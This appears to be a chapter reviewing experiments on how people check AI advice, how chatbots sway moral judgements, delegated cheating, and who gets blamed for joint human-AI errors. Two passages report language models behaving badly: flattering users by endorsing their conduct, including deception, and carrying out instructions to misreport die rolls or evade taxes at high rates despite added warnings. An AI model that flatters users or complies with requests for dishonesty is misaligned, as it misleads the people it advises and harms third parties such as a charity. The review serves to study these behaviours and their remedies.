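A human checker improves the result only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones, which is harder when the machine is more accurate. Suppose she catches 40 per cent of its mistakes. If the machine is right 75 per cent of the time, she can override up to about 13 per cent of its right answers before she does more harm than good. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she can override only about 2 per cent of them. Whatever share of mistakes she catches, she must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one in the first case, and more than 19 times as likely in the second. A checker who improves the results of this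 year's software may therefore worsen those of a more accurate version next year, even if she is just as skilled. With three or more possible answers, the condition is harder still to meet, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

The formula also helps to judge remedies for overreliance. Some might improve discrimination by leading people to override wrong answers more often relative to right ones. The gap between *c* and *w* is a simple measure of this. Others might only change how much people rely on the machine overall. If a warning makes people override an extra 10 per cent of the right answers and an extra 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the gap stays the same, and accuracy falls whenever the machine is right more than half the time. When the machine is right that often, a display that makes people accept more right and wrong answers in equal measure raises accuracy, although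 they then miss more of the machine's mistakes.

The analysis so far treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the scan software clears 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have clots. A doctor orders a second test for 20 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 who have no clot. Her checking lowers accuracy from 95 to 87.5 per cent, but it does more good than harm if missing a clot is more than about five times as bad as ordering a needless test.

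### Checking a machine's verdicts on used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a verdict from the AI model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had established the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75 per cent of them.

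Participants overrode the AI on 30.5 per cent of the listings. They overrode a right verdict on 20.8 per cent of all listings and a wrong one on 9.7 per cent. Because the task had two options, overriding a wrong verdict always gave the right answer, so their final accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or 63.9 per cent. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have matched the AI's accuracy of 75 per cent, about 11 points higher.

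Participants overrode 39 per cent of the wrong verdicts, so by the formula they could override about 13 per cent of the right ones without making the result worse. They overrode 28 per cent. Someone who overrode 30.5 per cent of the verdicts at random would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants did slightly better than that, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

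The experiment had no group that worked without the AI. It shows that participants would have done better to defer to the AI, but they may still have decided better with its help than they would have alone. They also received a fixed payment and never learned whether they had been right, which gave them little reason to take care and no chance to find out how good the AI was.

### Earlier experiments and the effect of feedback

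Older experiments found much the same. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding standard, since a team can fail it and still do much better than the person would have done alone.

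Results varied widely around the average. Teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions but did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is unsurprising, because people have more mistakes to correct when the AI is weak. The experiments used older systems, so the average is weak evidence about teams today, but the losses that occurred when the AI was better become more relevant as AI systems overtake people at more tasks. Such losses are not inevitable. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams reached 82 per cent, well above both their own first answers and a typical AI teammate.

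In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that only ten told participants whether they had been right. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

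Berger and colleagues measured each result in standard deviations, with zero meaning that the team did as well as the better of the person and the AI. Results averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but the data do not rule out no difference. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was larger, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations may therefore help once people can compare them with what turned out to be true. However, the 0.30 average comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48.

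None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the better results in studies with feedback may have some other cause. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments to settle it. Shaw and Nave assigned feedback at random, but always together with pay. Participants who got both were no more accurate with the chatbot than without it.

In three of the studies, Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case. They found that participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were if they had informative signals to learn from. This improves results, but participants may be learning to defer to the AI rather than to check it. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs. A bank, for example, never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

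### Explanations and evidence

Designers often hope that people will catch more of an AI's mistakes if they can see its reasoning. Mishra and colleagues tested this with four groups of participants. All of them saw the AI's overall verdict on each car. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw an explanation, the third also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, and the fourth saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

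| What participants saw | Right verdicts overridden | Wrong verdicts overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 27.9% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 28.1% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 22.6% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People with the most information were 5 points more accurate than people with the least, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong. The gap between the shares of wrong and right verdicts they overrode was 12.8 points, compared with 11.6 for people who saw only the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that either addition helped people recognise bad advice. If the AI had been right less than half the time, the same displays would probably have made people less accurate.

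When the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details agreed, seeing them reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that participants caught from 37.5 to 25 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them had almost no effect. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. It might be in other systems, but here the same model produced all the verdicts and could easily make the same mistake twice.

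Some forms of explanation may work better than others. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several. According to a trade-press summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists made the best diagnoses and relied on the AI more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But telling the AI to reason step by step also made its own answers 5 percentage points more accurate than a default instruction did. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from better checking, although Spitzer and colleagues report that the effect of the format held up in further tests.

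Evidence can show whether an AI system's answer is true, while an explanation describes how the system reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI system's verdict and could open the two documents behind it. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

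Participants used 73 per cent of the AI's right verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the used-car experiment. It made no significant difference whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that provided only links to outside sources, 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on them. Putting documents on the same screen as the verdict may make people more likely to read them.

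Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI's output successfully. This may be true, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what difference it made. People may have succeeded because the claims were easier to judge than the prices of used cars.

The experiment also did not count the time or risk involved in more research. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. If people doubted the verdicts of a 95 per cent accurate system at the same rates as in the experiment, they would send about 285 of every 1,000 claims for more research, including about 253 that the system had judged correctly. That may be acceptable for a newspaper that can check a claim in five minutes, but not for a hospital where more research means an operation.

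### Warnings and accuracy ratings

It is easier to remind people that the machine makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a reminder with 175 university students, who classified pictures of tissue from imaginary patients by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system labelled 60 of the pictures and got ten wrong. All ten had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, so the students could have seen the errors by looking carefully.

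Before the task, some students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Those who read nothing followed the AI's mistakes more often as the task went on. On the last five of the ten misleading pictures, they made significantly more errors than students who had read the 20 per cent warning. Over all ten pictures, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

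Students who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time did not differ significantly from those who read that it was correct 80 per cent of the time. The result gives some support to telling people the error rate, but little reason to prefer one wording, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error more than the accuracy. Students who read neither statement also estimated the error rate afterwards at 22 per cent, close to the actual rate of about 17 per cent, so they seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong but not in which cases.

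This experiment mainly measured errors on the pictures that the AI got wrong, so it cannot show whether the warning helped students tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones or just made them more suspicious in general. In another experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people who read a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI. So a general warning is a weak defence against the errors of a system that people don't need. A note that the AI misjudges pictures with slightly more light cells than dark ones would probably be more useful, because people would know which answers to check.

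After their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, Qazi and several of the same colleagues tested a warning that varied from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and traffic light rating its recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models of different families.

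Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most encouraging result for a warning, partly because half of the recommendations were sound, so a general increase in suspicion would have led physicians to reject some good advice. But an overall score doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy.

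The nudge trial also gave physicians new information about each case, since the traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other models. Physicians could have improved by following the light without examining the recommendation more closely. That would still help patients, but physicians would then be relying on the light, which will be misleading when all the models make the same mistake. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the first AI made people rely on the first less, whether or not it was right. They also cite studies in which information about how likely each answer was to be correct helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the quality of the rating seems to matter more than whether there is one.

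### Machines that sometimes give no answer

Software can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the scan software is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and can identify 100 scans on which it is right only half the time. If it gives no answer on those, it is right on 850 of the remaining 900. If a doctor accepts those 900 answers and reads the other 100 scans herself, getting 70 right, the total is 920. This requires the software to identify the scans it is likely to get wrong, but doesn't require the doctor to spot its mistakes.

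People's reactions to such a system could undo this advantage. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI advised some people on every decision but gave others no advice on two of the first six. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

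Among the participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 53 per cent switched when the AI sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38 per cent when it always gave it. Among the rest, 68 per cent switched when the AI sometimes withheld advice and 73 per cent when it always gave it, though this difference could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when they received less advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgement, and that they gradually stop considering the advice.

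The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, and the AI withheld advice at random rather than when its confidence was low. The experiment therefore shows that withholding advice can change how much people rely on an AI, but not that it helps them tell good advice from bad. People who become more willing to accept the answers they receive will also accept more of the wrong ones, so their greater reliance is an improvement only if the AI has withheld enough of its mistakes.

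### Keeping the judgements separate

All these remedies still require a person to decide whether the machine is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure that removes this step. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides the case.

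Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets to compare separate judgements with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The datasets contained more than 41,000 human decisions about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading news headlines. They calculated that separate judgements would have been more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

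Using separate judgements was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. People who received the AI's advice after reaching their own answer usually kept their answer when the two disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. The second person was therefore slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but most of the procedure's advantage comes from giving the AI's answers more weight.

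This also casts doubt on a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which people have to think about a case, for instance by giving their own answer, before they see the machine's. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces overreliance but takes more effort. However, people who have already committed to an answer may also resist good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking people for a first answer may work best when someone else settles any disagreement with the machine.

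The procedure needs more staff, because the second person would have had to judge 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data. A bank with 200 applications a day would need 44 to 98 extra reviews daily. The procedure also needs people who can do the task unaided. In the one task where people were barely better than chance, spotting fake hotel reviews, separate judgements did worse than some forms of advice with explanations. These data also do not yet show how people behave when they know they are part of such a procedure, and a first reviewer might take less care if she expects a colleague to correct her.

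### When a check lowers accuracy

An organisation may want a person to check every case even if this makes the results less accurate. Berger and colleagues mention a common reason: people can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. A loan applicant may also reasonably want a person to look at his file, take his objections seriously and explain the decision.

Suppose that lending software is right 75 per cent of the time, and that a bank's officers check its recommendations as well as the participants checked the verdicts on used cars. For every 1,000 applicants, the officers would correct 97 wrong recommendations and overturn 208 right ones, so the bank would make 111 more mistakes than if it had accepted every recommendation. These mistakes would include loans to people who cannot repay them and refusals of people who could.

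David Enoch's argument for moral deference applies here too, since the officers put other people at greater risk by insisting on their own judgement. It is less decisive than in his original case, because human checking lets an applicant question the decision and get an answer, and he might accept a slightly higher chance of a mistake in return. It is harder to believe that he would accept an extra 11 mistakes in every 100 decisions, especially if the officer had two minutes for his file and can offer no explanation except that his score was low.

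The bank could give applicants much of this at a lower cost. It could make an officer responsible for explaining each decision, but require her to get a colleague's agreement before overriding the software. It could also fully review any refusal that an applicant contests. If the software is right in only half of the contested cases, a reviewer improves the result as long as she overrides wrong refusals more often than right ones. But people object only if they suspect a mistake, so the bank would still have to pay someone to look for patterns that no single applicant can see.

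## Experiments on moral advice from machines and on delegated cheating

Researchers can seldom score a machine's moral advice as right or wrong, unlike most of the advice in the experiments described so far. They therefore measure how far people move towards the advice and try to work out why. Other experiments study people who use a machine to do something they know is wrong.

### From trolley problems to everyday choices

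Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported the best-known early experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They used trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other. ChatGPT's answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Participants tended to agree with the answer they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most thought they would have reached the same judgement without it.

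The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Participants read a fixed text rather than talking to a chatbot, and few people ever have to choose between one death and five. The experiment also did not show whether participants were persuaded by the chatbot's reasons or just accepted its verdict. Only accepting the verdict is moral deference, so the philosophical objections to deference do not apply to participants who were persuaded by the reasons.

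Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two in three experiments that gave British participants everyday dilemmas. (Landes is also one of the philosophers who argued for moral advisers that ask questions.) In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

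In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced their answers.

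The experiment was small, so Landes and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The results are compatible with the label having changed the effect of the advice by about ten points, which is most of that effect.

### Deferring or responding to reasons

People who defer to an adviser should be influenced less by one they think is poor, and about as much by a bare recommendation as by one with reasons. People who respond to reasons can accept a good reason from a bad adviser, but a bare recommendation gives them little to respond to. Landes and colleagues tested these two signs of deference separately.

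To test whether the adviser's record matters, the researchers had 490 people judge a dilemma and then try out a chatbot called AdviceAI. They had instructed it to give half of the participants useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who were not doing their share of a project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then read a sensible passage about the original dilemma, supposedly by AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again.

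Participants noticed the difference between the advisers, rating the good one at 38 and the bad one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. But the reported figures imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. The size of this shift is probably not typical, because Landes and colleagues had picked two dilemmas in which advice had worked well in the first experiment.

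This looks like evidence that people respond to reasons, because a bad record did not put them off. The third experiment suggests otherwise. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, and it always recommended the selfish option, but they saw different support for it:

- One group read the sensible reasons from the earlier experiments.
- Another read a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the text about as long.
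- The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive, while absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that adding a short justification to a recommendation about a trolley-style dilemma did not make it more persuasive.

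The inference is plausible, but the experiments do not fully establish it. If the groups were about the same size, the average shift was roughly 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without, and the experiments could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The sensible reasons were also fairly obvious, such as that an extra $100 is useful and that the uncle will probably understand. A person told to take the better offer can think of these herself, and she would then be responding to reasons even though the chatbot had not given any.

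Landes and colleagues also never tested a recommendation without reasons from the bad adviser. In their second experiment, its final advice came with sensible reasons, which may have made up for its record. We therefore don't know whether people would accept an unexplained moral verdict from a system they had just seen give bad advice. Testing this would show directly whether users follow Lange's rule that they should reconsider their deference after repeated errors.

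People are poor judges of what influences them. Most participants in the third experiment denied that the chatbot had affected their answer. Those who had read sensible reasons were more likely to report rethinking their answer, although they had hardly moved further. The shifts were modest. Whether the advice came with sensible reasons or none, the average answer went from 25 to 17 on a scale where zero was neutral, so most of the original preference for keeping the promise remained.

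People may also misjudge a machine's moral advice by taking its intelligence as a sign that it has good values. Myers and Everett (2026) warn against this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* More capable systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer could leave out.

### Chatbots with a moral theory

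Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o and had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. One chatbot argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

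They measured people's leanings with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has good enough results to justify it on utilitarian grounds, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, the benefits are too small, and both theories reject the act. Suppose a person rejects the harm in a share *q* of the first ten and a share *p* of the second ten. Her utilitarian score is

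*U* = *p* − *q*,

which shows how much the consequences affect her answer. Her deontological score is

*D* = *q* / (1 − *U*),

which shows how often she rejects harm when consequences do not decide the matter. Someone who rejects the harm in five of the first ten dilemmas and nine of the second ten scores 0.4 on *U* and about 0.83 on *D*. If someone's answers are perfectly utilitarian, *U* is 1 and *D* is undefined, so Lyu and colleagues excluded the few people who answered this way.

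In their first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The published scores are on a different scale from the formulas, since they can be negative:

| Chatbot | Leaning measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
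| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and had no clear effect on the other leaning. After two weeks, about 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. Both scores fell, and Lyu and colleagues report no test of whether one fell more than the other, though they describe the deontological effect as fading and the utilitarian one as stable.

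They also think that participants internalised the chatbots' arguments. This is possible, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas. Participants who remembered their decisions about particular cases, or the chatbot's arguments about them, would show a lasting shift without having changed their general outlook. New dilemmas would have tested this better. The study also had no group without a chatbot, but the two groups moved in opposite directions, so practice or the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result.

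A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who answered the dilemmas alone. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leaning, and people with a stronger leaning were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect.

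This finding is weaker than the one about the dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's leanings, so the link between leanings and votes is a correlation. And because every policy would have changed the law, the experiment can't show whether deontological participants objected to the policies themselves or to change in general. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such people prefer to avoid taking part in anything that might be wrong, which would lead them to favour leaving the law as it is.

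Each chatbot argued for one theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. Ordinary chatbots rarely stick to one theory like this, so the results are better evidence of what a determined designer could do than of what happens to a typical user.

### Counterarguments with younger and older adults

A chatbot may also challenge a judgement that someone has already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan judged two trolley problems. In the switch dilemma, they could save five people by diverting the trolley towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, they could save the five only by pushing a man to his death in front of the trolley. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against the judgement they had just made, read the argument aloud, and judged again.

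About 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37 per cent in the footbridge dilemma. Older people did so more often:

| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

This age difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), though older people moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the older people who reversed their judgement scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

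The experiment had no group that read the same arguments from a human, which Tamura and colleagues list as its first limitation. We therefore can't tell whether people were responding to a machine or to any reasonable objection. The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading any arguments. An experimenter reminded participants of their answers before showing them a case against those answers, and some may have thought they were expected to reconsider.

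Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, because 84 per cent of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12 per cent of the older group. Previous use did not predict reversals when the researchers analysed it alongside age, but the groups differed too much in previous use for that analysis to distinguish the two effects reliably.

General trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind either. People were more likely to reverse their judgement if they had found it difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust did predict who followed wrong answers, though they measured trust only afterwards.

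A reversal is not necessarily a failure, because people sometimes ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument on a hard question. Neither dilemma has an agreed answer against which to judge the change.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 AI models and humans responded to people who described their own conduct, which in some cases included deceiving or manipulating someone. The models endorsed the conduct about 50% more often than the humans did.

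In experiments with more than 1,600 people, participants either considered a quarrel described in writing or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, than those who received less agreeable answers. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the system again.

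The study compared two kinds of chatbot, so it shows the effect of flattery, but not the effect of asking a chatbot instead of a friend, who may also take one's side. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. A person who has cooled down may not need a chatbot's encouragement to apologise.

Even so, the result is a problem for the rule that people should defer to a source with a good record. A user describing a quarrel tells only her own side, so even a system with excellent judgement would have poor evidence. Because people prefer answers that flatter them, their satisfaction is a bad guide to the adviser's quality. The "seems good enough" check that Landes and colleagues describe would offer little protection here, since few people look for faults in advice that supports their side.

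### Telling a machine to cheat

People who delegate a task to a machine may also delegate the cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments on this, most of them using a die-roll task. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earned 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

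In the first main study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program to report for them. Participants who wrote rules told the program which number to report for each possible roll. Those who trained it chose one of three sets of example data, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. Those who set a goal turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

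In the second study, 801 people took part, and those with access to a program could choose whether to use it. The figures below cover those who did, and the two studies gave almost the same results:

| Method of reporting | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

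The 15 per cent figure should be read with care, because it counts as honest only the people who chose the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting. Someone who turned the dial one step towards profit counted as a partial cheat. If everyone had chosen a setting at random, about 14 per cent (one in seven) would have counted as honest. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers actually reported, and their main findings held, as they did when the ends of the dial had different labels. The way people give instructions clearly affects how much they cheat, though the size of the difference depends partly on how cheating is counted.

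Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, and nobody was obviously harmed. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which cheating in this task predicted fare-dodging and dishonest selling, so behaviour in the task probably partly reflects how honest people are elsewhere. But the results don't show how many people would cheat for larger sums.

### Why a vague instruction may ease the conscience

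Köbis and colleagues explain their results by most people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which holds them back from cheating even when nobody would catch them. Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" can hardly avoid noticing that she is telling the program to lie. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, she never has to state the lie, because the program works out what to report, and she can tell herself that she only expressed a preference.

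The experiments measured what people chose. The first study assigned the methods at random, so it is good evidence that the method caused the difference. The claim about conscience is an inference. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, among other things, but found no clear way to interpret the answers.

Some of their other results are hard to explain by vagueness. People who write rules have to spell out the lie, yet 25 per cent of them cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to tell a series of lies, or find lying easier when a program delivers the lies.

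About half of participants chose to delegate, whichever method they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the vaguer methods were available, as would be expected if people were looking for an excuse. Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language could be as vague as they liked, but by their own account only about a quarter of their instructions asked for any cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules.

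Another possibility is that the vaguer methods made cheating look permitted. A participant who sees "maximize profit" printed on a dial, or finds false reports in one of the three data sets offered, may reasonably think the researchers consider cheating acceptable. A participant who has to invent a dishonest rule gets no such hint. The moral-cost explanation is still plausible, but to confirm it, an experiment would have to vary vagueness and apparent permission separately.

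The reason matters for how much blame people deserve. In the die-roll task, nobody could earn more than 35 cents without a false report, so anyone who set the dial to maximum profit knew enough to see that she was asking for lies. Instructions at work are usually more ambiguous. A bank manager who tells lending software to maximise profit may sincerely expect it to find more reliable borrowers. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing company whose algorithm, told to maximise profit, urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges. A manager who suspects that something like this might happen and prefers not to find out is in much the same position as John, who threw away the booklet that explained what the button did.

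### Whether the agent carries out the instruction

Delegated cheating requires the agent to cooperate. To compare human and machine agents, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write plain-language instructions for each. They then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

People did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of other people, but the machines complied more often. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. Across this task and a later one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions, even though they earned more by complying. The gap remained when human agents received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for humans,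 so differences in wording did not cause it.

Delegating to machines could greatly increase the total amount of cheating even if nobody's intentions get worse. In the die-roll task, about 15 per cent of people's instructions asked for full cheating. If 1,000 people delegated, about 150 would make this request. Human agents would carry out 38 to 60 of these requests, while a model that complied 98 per cent of the time would carry out 147. Machines may also make delegation cheap enough that more people do it.

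Köbis and colleagues also attribute the human agents' refusals to moral reluctance, since an agent who lies for someone else still has to think of herself as a liar. The explanation is easier to accept here, because refusing cost the agents money and brought them no obvious benefit.

The tax task made the harm more concrete. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so anyone who under-declared was taking money from a charity. This time, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, which was less often than in the die-roll task but well above the human rate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that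 the models were more cautious because tax evasion is a familiar wrong.

They also tried to prevent compliance by adding warnings. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to reduce compliance by the three newer models. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and appeared at the end of the user's message. This kind of warning requires someone to foresee each form of cheating and write a ban for it, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to include one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

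A human assistant who refuses to falsify a report does not need such a list. She can recognise an unfamiliar kind of dishonesty, ask what the instruction means, or tell someone else about it. An organisation that replaces her with an agent may lose this check without noticing, because her job description probably never mentioned it. A simple precaution is to let people keep doing such tasks themselves. In both the die-roll and tax experiments with language models, 74 per cent of participants who had tried delegating said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

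## Experiments and surveys on who gets blamed

People who work with a machine may get the blame for its mistakes whether or not they deserve it. Colleagues, employers and juries decide whom to blame, often without knowing who controlled what. Psychologists study these decisions by describing a harm and asking people who was responsible. Their experiments can test whether people blame the nearest human for failures that person could hardly have prevented, which is the worry behind the idea of the moral crumple zone, but they cannot settle who deserves blame.

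The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people hold someone more responsible for a mistake made jointly with an AI system than for one made jointly with another human. In others, they blame the AI system far more than the person who used it.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read that two team members processed loan applications together and that an investigation later found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, while the second was a human colleague for some participants and an AI system for others. The story never revealed which member had made the mistake. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much of the responsibility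 belonged to the first member.

| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Human paired with AI | Human paired with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | Another employee | 65 | 51 |
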